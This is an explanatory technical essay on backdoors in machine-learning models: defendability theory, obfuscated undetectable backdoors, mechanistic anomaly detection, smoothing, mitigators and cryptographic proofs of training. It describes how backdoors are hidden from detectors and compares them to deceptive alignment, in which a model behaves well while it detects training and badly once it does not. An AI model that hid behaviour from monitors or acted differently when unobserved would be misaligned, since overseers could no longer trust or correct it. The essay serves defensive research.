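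The difference comes from where the triggers lie. In the three-dimensional example of poisoning, the trigger uses a coordinate that is zero in all real data, so a random draw from those data would never produce a triggered input. A bank that relearned the classifier from real inputs would learn nothing about the right weight on that coordinate, so its vote on a triggered input could be right or wrong.

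Conversely, the attacker in the game can sometimes succeed even when the class has no capacity to memorize. In the earlier example of linear classifiers on a disc, the attacker has to rotate the boundary past $x^*$ to change the answer there, which also changes the answers in two wedges. The wedges stay within the limit $\varepsilon$ only if $x^*$ was close to the boundary, which has probability about $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a defender who accepted every input would lose only about one game in a thousand.

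The attacker's powers differ too. As Kaneko points out, the attacker in the game chooses the function directly, which a poisoner never does.

### Defence in polynomial time

A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one over some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. The limit on $\varepsilon$ is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computing power loses above the threshold.

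Every class that an efficient PAC learner can learn is also efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the same vote but replaces the slow prediction method with the PAC learner. For 99% confidence, the defence needs 922 votes, each with its own training run, so it takes polynomial time but still a lot of computation.

The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a random oracle, an idealised public source of random answers. A counterexample is a set of $2^n$ functions, each with its own random labels from the oracle. No efficient learner can predict such a function, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. An attacker cannot find a valid $f^*$ either, because the functions differ too much from one another. With $n=20$, there are about a million functions on a million inputs, and even the closest two almost certainly disagree on more than 49% of the inputs.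 The defender can therefore win by accepting every input.

The defender wins trivially here because the attacker cannot insert a backdoor, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class by letting each function store one exception, an input with its own fixed label. The attacker can then insert a backdoor, and the defender can detect it by checking whether the input it received is the stored exception. They conjecture that one-way functions would give a similar example without the oracle. They have not found a natural class that efficient algorithms can defend but not learn, and they regard finding one as a central challenge. Their candidate is the class of circuits whose depth grows only with $\log n$, which no efficient algorithm can learn if a certain problem about cube roots is hard.

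### Obfuscation as a barrier

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general polynomial-size circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to hide a backdoor from someone inspecting the model. Here it also hides the trigger from a defender who examines the input containing it.

The attacker's original function is a pseudorandom function with a secret key $K$, obfuscated so that nobody can read the key. Once the attacker knows $x^*$, it "punctures" the key. The punctured key gives the correct output everywhere except at $x^*$, where the correct output looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that stores the wrong answer for $x^*$ and uses the punctured key for every other input.

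To prove that this works, Christiano and colleagues consider an intermediate program that uses the punctured key but stores the correct answer for $x^*$. It computes the same function as the original, so no efficient tester can tell the two apart after obfuscation. It differs from the backdoored program in only one stored bit, and no efficient tester can tell whether that bit is right or wrong, because the correct bit looks uniformly random. An efficient defender who receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing which it has.

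The obstacle is purely computational. The two functions disagree on one input in $2^n$, and a class of circuits with $R$-bit descriptions has VC dimension at most $R$, so with 128-bit inputs and trillion-bit descriptions, a defender with unlimited computation would lose with probability below $10^{-25}$. A polynomial-time defender with the original key $K$ would also win easily, by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the output of the function it was given.

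### Looking at how the answer came about

Decision trees allow a much faster defence than relearning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree once, count how many different bits it checked, and reject the input if there were too many.

Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$. The defender rejects any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits before reaching a leaf. A random input reaches each leaf that deep with probability below 1/100,000, so the defender rejects less than 1% of clean inputs.

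By the same reasoning, the original tree almost certainly checks at most 16 bits on $x^*$. Suppose the backdoored tree checks $b$ bits. Every input that matches $x^*$ on all the bits that either tree checks reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(16+b)}$ of all inputs, which can be below $10^{-10}$ only if $b$ is at least 18. The defender therefore rejects the trigger. Intuitively, a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a very specific condition, which a tree can check only along a long path.

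Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way the function computes its answer. For logical formulas, such a defence might look for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. The same paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, in which this fails. The function "$x_{n-1}$ and $x_n$" has a backdoored version that differs from it only on the input $(1,\dots,1,0)$. That version can be written so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. An equivalent formula exposes the backdoor because it contains the term "$x_1$ and $x_2$ and … and $x_{n-1}$", which is almost never true, but a defender would have to know which rewriting to try.

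Researchers have begun to test similar ideas on neural networks in work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs that a model handles by an abnormal internal process. For example, an image classifier might answer "airplane" because of wings and a fuselage or because of a trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines whether the model's behaviour on an input can be attributed to trusted data, rather than analysing internal activations. It uses backdoors as its main test and reports competitive results on adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs too. Success on known attacks is a weaker result than defendability, which requires a strategy to work against every attacker who knows it.

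### Networks from ordinary training

The obfuscation theorem concerns the worst case, in which the attacker chooses and obfuscates both the original function and the backdoored one. Since neural networks can compute any Boolean circuit, the theorem rules out an efficient detector that works on every network. A detector for trained networks has to exploit some property that ordinary training leaves in place and an obfuscator removes.

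It is unclear how much ordinary training obfuscates a network. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the theorem's construction, but it is much more plausible that a network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense. Most trained networks are already largely opaque to the people who study them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) answers the objection that gradient descent "is not a cryptographer" with the hypothesis that standard safety training can itself do the obfuscating, without deliberate effort by an adversary. This remains a hypothesis, and hiding a behaviour from particular detectors is much easier than hiding it from all efficient ones.

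The Center's title compares a backdoored model to one that behaves well while it detects signs of training and badly once they are gone. No outsider plants this behaviour, so the training process takes the attacker's place. The Center argues that such a model would probably meet the statistical condition for defence. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of weights, training would expose and correct bad behaviour on much more than one input in $d$. The voting defence might still not help, because it relies on the trigger being random. Here the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, and retraining could produce the same behaviour again. The Center therefore puts more hope in mechanistic defences.

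The computational no-coincidence conjecture, also from the Center, concerns whether inscrutable networks are common or only possible. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* gives a version for neural networks with $2n$ input bits and $n$ outputs. For $n=10$, there are about a million inputs, and a network with random weights should give all-negative outputs on about a thousand of them. If the outputs were independent, the chance of this happening on no input would be below $10^{-400}$. The conjecture is that some efficient program can verify a short explanation for every network with such an unlikely property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random networks.

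Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, identify which random networks suit this question. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. An ordinary ReLU does not average zero, but it does if one subtracts $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ (about 0.40) from its output. They argue that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and should be expected in real models. Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture and suspects that when a random network has the property, the reason may be completely obscure. Either answer would be only indirect evidence about backdoors,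 because trained weights are not random.

A defender who watched the training has more information than one who sees only the finished weights. In the obfuscation proof, the original key would expose the trigger, and records of training might do the same for a real network. The full record is enormous, however, so Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center has asked whether a short digest could always replace it. Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA. The "training record" is a very long number $x$, the "model" is $b^x$ modulo $N$, and the defender wants to compute $c^x$ modulo $N$ for other bases $c$. If $N=33$ and $x=1{,}000{,}003$, the defender needs only the remainder of $x$ after division by 20, which is 3, so $2^x$ is equal to $2^3=8$ modulo 33. But the 20 is calculated from the factors of 33, as $(3-1)(11-1)$. For a large $N$ that nobody can factor, a short digest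 still exists, but there is no known efficient way to compute it from the record.

The Alignment Research Center proposes changing the game to match these situations more closely. One version would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, to stand in for observing training. Another would let the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, and a third would limit the attacker's computing power.

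## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one can treat every model as if it had a backdoor. It can use the model in a way that stops triggers from working, or control the training so closely that Snoogle cannot plant a backdoor. Neither approach involves looking for the backdoor, so it doesn't matter how well Snoogle has hidden it. But these approaches reduce accuracy, rely on a strong assumption about the data, or require a great deal of extra computation.

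### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Smoothing replaces the model's answer to an input with its average answer to many noisy copies of that input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse it for a model $h$ that returns a score between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+t)],\qquad t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

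where the noise radius $\sigma$ sets how far the copies spread from $x$. They prove two bounds:

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{err}(\bar h)\le\mathrm{err}(h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the average distance from the true score, $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $L$ limits how much the true score can change per unit of distance.

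The first bound limits how much a small change to the input can change the average score, and it holds for every model, including one Snoogle designed maliciously. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs come from almost the same distribution, so their average scores are almost the same. The published proof drops a cross term, but the bound is correct. A standard fact about normal distributions gives a smaller constant, about 0.80 instead of $e\sqrt2\approx3.84$.

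The second bound limits the loss of accuracy. It assumes that real inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true score is 0 outside it, so the score has to fade to 0 at the edge. The bank doesn't have to rely on these assumptions, because it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own data.

For example, suppose a loan application consists of four numbers, with amounts in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves it if its score is above 0. Let $L=0.01$ and $\sigma=2$. Smoothing then adds at most 0.08 to the average error. Requesting 20,013 dollars instead of 20,000 changes the input by 0.013 and the smoothed score by at most 0.025. The bank would still reject an application with a score of −0.3, but it might approve one with a score of −0.01. To raise a score by 1, Snoogle would have to change the requested amount by more than 520 dollars.

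The bank can only estimate the average, by running the model on a random sample of noisy copies of the input. About 1,060 copies bring the sampling error below 0.1 with 99% probability, and about 106,000 bring it below 0.01. The number of copies needed does not depend on the length of the input.

### An attacker who knows the noise radius

Smoothing works only if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. If Snoogle knows $\sigma$, it can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a signature backdoor with an error-correcting code can survive the noise as long as $\sigma$ is much smaller than the change to the input. The bank can respond by raising $\sigma$, but the possible loss of accuracy grows in proportion, and in the extreme case the noise needed to disable the backdoor also makes the model useless.

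The backdoor hidden in random Fourier features is close to this extreme. With 100 coordinates, its key has a length of 20. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ shifts each cosine by about five periods, so the network's outputs on the noisy copies barely depend on the original input.

Snoogle can also corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input. For example, it might build a model that approves any application resembling that of a particular friend. Very few real applications fall into that neighbourhood, so the bank's accuracy test will not detect the corruption. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out that smoothing fails here because it queries the model only near the input in question, and that an attacker can cause the same corruption by poisoning an honest trainer's data. The two bounds on smoothing still hold, so the smoothed score varies little around the friend's application and the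 average error stays low, but the friend's score is wrong.

### Computing an answer from random queries

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proposes querying the model at random inputs from the whole data source instead. It uses random self-reducibility, the idea from the 1980s that, for some functions, one can work out the value at any chosen input from the values at random inputs.

Linear functions are the simplest case. If $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$, then

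$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

for every $r$. Take $f(x)=7x$ modulo 100, and suppose that a backdoored model gives 0 at $x=13$, where the right answer is 91. The user picks a random $r$, say 58, and asks the model for $f(71)$ and $f(58)$. The answers are 97 and 6, and their difference is 91. The model never sees the number 13.

If $r$ is uniformly random, so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. An attacker who chooses $x$ therefore has no influence on which inputs the model receives. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of all inputs, chosen by the attacker. Each of the two queries has at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer, so the difference between the two answers is right at least 80% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 random values of $r$ and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is below one in ten million.

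This method also defeats the signature backdoor, because its queries are random and a random input has only a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature. The user doesn't need to know how far a trigger moves the input. Corrupting the model around one input doesn't help the attacker either, since random queries rarely land there.

### Global and local mitigation

Goldwasser and colleagues formalize backdoor removal by defining a mitigator, an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model $f$ and draw labelled examples from the data source $\mathcal D$. A global mitigator returns a complete new model, while a local mitigator receives one input $x^*$ and returns only an answer for it, which can take much less work.

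The definition requires an ideal distribution of clean models for each data source in some specified family. This distribution may depend on $\mathcal D$ but not on $f$. The mitigator is secure if two conditions hold for every $f$ with a loss of at most $\varepsilon_0$:

- The mitigator's output has practically the same distribution as a model drawn from the ideal distribution.
- The output has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_1$, except with negligible probability.

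"Negligible" is relative to a security parameter $s$, which the user can raise by doing more work. For global mitigation, "practically the same" means that the total variation distance is negligible. For local mitigation with numerical answers, it means that for every $x^*$, including one the attacker chose, the answer is within $\delta$ of the ideal model's answer except with negligible probability.

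The ideal distribution does not depend on $f$, so the user gets essentially the same result from a backdoored model as from one trained honestly. The result may still be wrong for some customers, as with any imperfect model, but Snoogle cannot choose which customers benefit.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate, which the bank can test on a sample of labelled examples. It also requires the true labels to have a certain structure, such as being close to a linear function. The bank generally has to assume this structure, and the guarantee does not hold if the labels lack it. But the assumption is about the true labels rather than the model, so Snoogle cannot make it false by building the model differently.

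A bank with enough labelled examples could discard the suspect model and train its own, so mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

### True labels with a few large components

The theorem on global mitigation applies to inputs made of $n$ coordinates, each 1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Every function on such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the coordinates. For example, the majority vote of three coordinates is

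$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is $\tau$-heavy if each of its weights is either 0 or at least $\tau$ in size, so the majority vote is $\tfrac12$-heavy. If the true labels are close to a $\tau$-heavy function, the mitigator works as follows:

1. Query the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities that have large weights in a function.
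2. Discard the model's own weights, and estimate the weight of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples.
3. Return the weighted sum of the listed parities.

The attacker could influence the result only through the list of parities. If the suspect model and the $\tau$-heavy function both have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, their weights for any parity differ by at most $\tau/3$. A parity in the heavy function therefore has a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ in the suspect model, and any other parity has a weight of at most $\tau/3$. The algorithm lists every parity with a weight of at least $2\tau/3$ and none with a weight below $\tau/2$, so it returns the same list for every suspect model that meets this error bound.

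The suspect model must already be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, its error rate must be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, which is 0.17% even for the majority of three coordinates. The tax authority's model in the paper's opening example is 90% accurate, so it would not qualify.

A more interesting case is that of decision trees that ask at most $\log_2 n$ questions, which are $2/n$-heavy. With 1,024 coordinates and ten questions, the suspect model may make only one error in about 38 million inputs. The number of labelled examples is of the order of

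$$\frac{s+\log(1/\tau)}{\tau^2(\varepsilon_1-4\varepsilon_0)}.$$

For $s=40$ and a target error of 1%, this is about a billion, ignoring constant factors. The mitigator can still take much less computation than learning, because it runs in polynomial time, whereas the standard method for learning such functions takes on the order of $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$ here.

### True labels close to a linear function

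The subtraction trick has to be changed for numerical inputs. Suppose the inputs are distributed uniformly over a bounded convex region, such as a ball. Then $x^*+r$ may fall outside the region, where the model's accuracy does not apply. Even when $x^*+r$ stays inside, its distribution depends on $x^*$, so an attacker who chooses $x^*$ can steer the queries towards corrupted inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through $x^*$, each of which is uniformly distributed over the region when considered on its own. The first point $x$ is simply a random one. The second lies on the segment that runs from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the region. If the segment has length $t$, the distance $r$ of the second point from $x^*$ has density

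$$q(r)=\frac{n\,r^{n-1}}{t^n}.$$

Choosing the second point uniformly along the segment would not work. If $x^*$ is the centre of a ball, half of the second points would lie within half a radius of it, although that region contains only a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the ball's volume.

A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so its values at two points determine its value at $x^*$. For example, suppose the model gives 6.8 at distance 0.9 from $x^*$ and 6.6 at distance 0.8 along the same line. The function rises by 2 per unit of distance, so its value at $x^*$ is $6.8-0.9\cdot2=5$. The mitigator repeats this with many pairs and takes the median of the results, so a minority of corrupted answers cannot shift it far.

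Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the model had given 6.81 and 6.59, the estimate would have been 4.83, turning two errors of 0.01 into one of 0.17. The magnification grows with the number of dimensions because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. With 1,000 coordinates, the two distances typically differ by only about a thousandth of the segment's length. The mitigator discards pairs that would multiply an error by more than about $4n$, which leaves at least one pair in eight.

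The theorem applies when the suspect model and some linear function are both within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. The mitigator's answer is then within $\delta$ of that linear function at every $x^*$, except with negligible probability. The mitigator uses $320s$ pairs of points, regardless of $n$, and no labelled examples. For $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, the suspect model has to be within 0.000005 of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs.

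The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the range of $\pm\delta$. A second theorem improves on this if the true labels are a linear function plus independent random noise that rarely takes large values. The mitigator then compares the model with some labelled examples, estimates the systematic error the attacker introduced and subtracts it. The corrected answers are right on average for every $x^*$. Errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, or about 500 instead of 1,000 when there are 1,000 coordinates.

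### True labels close to a polynomial

The same method works for polynomials of degree $k$, with $k+1$ points on each line instead of two. It needs on the order of $ks$ queries and no labelled examples, whereas learning such a polynomial from scratch takes $n^{\Theta(k)}$ examples. However, errors now grow by a factor on the order of $(nk^2)^k$, which, with the constants in the proof, is about four billion for a quadratic function of 100 coordinates.

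Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the mitigator has to recover the true polynomial. For example, the true polynomial on a ball of radius 1 might be either 0 or $1-\|x\|^2$. In 100 dimensions, the second function is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always returns 0 is a good approximation to both, so the mitigator cannot tell from its answers whether the correct value at the centre is 0 or 1.

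### How much structure real data have

The theorems behind these mitigators assume both simple labels and evenly spread inputs, which is the main obstacle to using the mitigators. Real loan applications do not fill a convex region evenly. Photographs are not evenly spread either, since random combinations of pixel values do not look like photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and regard finding broader families of suitable data as a central task for future work.

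A mitigator needs some structure in the data to benefit from querying the model. If the labels follow no pattern, a mitigator that can only query the model has no advantage over learning from scratch, because the answer to one query gives no information about any other input. A 2009 theorem by Feldman implies that a method that has to work for every distribution of inputs gains practically nothing from querying a model, even an uncorrupted one, compared with using random labelled examples.

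Mitigation also removes anything else that does not fit the assumed structure. Suppose the true labels are linear except for 1% of customers, and Snoogle's model handles these exceptions correctly. The linear mitigator replaces the model's answers for them with the linear function's, so the bank loses the correct exceptions along with any backdoor. If a linear function is good enough, the bank could also fit one itself, which takes only somewhat more than 1,000 labelled examples when there are 1,000 coordinates and little noise. Mitigation therefore helps most when the function is hard to learn from examples.

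### Checking the training itself

The bank could also prevent Snoogle from planting a backdoor. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a computation was done correctly, and checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. Snoogle would train the model and send the bank both the model and a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. If Snoogle had done anything else, the bank would reject the proof with high probability.

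The proof must also cover the random numbers, because otherwise it would accept a model with the random Fourier features backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies:

- The bank supplies the random numbers as part of the input.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

For joint generation, each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them and combine the strings bit by bit. No server can change its string after seeing the others, so the combination is truly random if at least one server's string is.

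A proof of correct sampling also has to rule out repeated attempts. Suppose one in a thousand honest training runs produces a model that approves a certain customer's application. If Snoogle could choose the seed of a standard random number generator, it could try a few thousand seeds and deliver a model that approves this customer, and every step of that model's training would be correct.

### When the provider chooses the algorithm

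A proof of training shows that Snoogle followed the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure was good. This is enough if the bank knows exactly how to train the model and lacks only the computers. Many customers also pay for expertise, and let the provider choose the architecture, the data and the training method. Snoogle could then propose a procedure that includes the backdoor, such as an architecture with a signature check, and give a valid proof that it followed that procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this case as considerably harder and leave it open.

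Poisoning the agreed data causes a similar problem, because a correct training run then learns the trigger and the proof is still valid. The bank could make partitioning and voting part of the agreed algorithm, but it would then bear the overhead of both defences.

### The cost of proofs of training

Proving that training was done correctly is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is because training runs are long and often use randomness, and because each step depends on the state left by earlier ones.

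The time needed to prove that training was done correctly varies widely between systems. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes proofs of training as feasible for useful but limited models. It reports that the VeriML system took 16.7 seconds to generate a proof for a small image network on the MNIST digits, compared with 1.5 seconds for the same computation without a proof. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so the bank would have saved only 0.3 seconds by checking it instead of doing the computation itself. Another system, zkDL, used graphics processors to prove each update of a network with ten million parameters in under a second.

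Proving the training of larger networks is still slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image network from 2014. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step of training a large language model.

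Fine-tuning is more manageable to prove if it changes only a small set of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 or 31 seconds of proving time per step, depending on the configuration, so 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. The final proof is about four megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds. But the proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model Snoogle started from.

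Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training by having the trainer prove a test result instead. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then chooses the test sequences, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to them. The trainer proves how well the committed model performs on these sequences without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. However, like the bank's own accuracy test, this test would almost certainly miss a backdoor.
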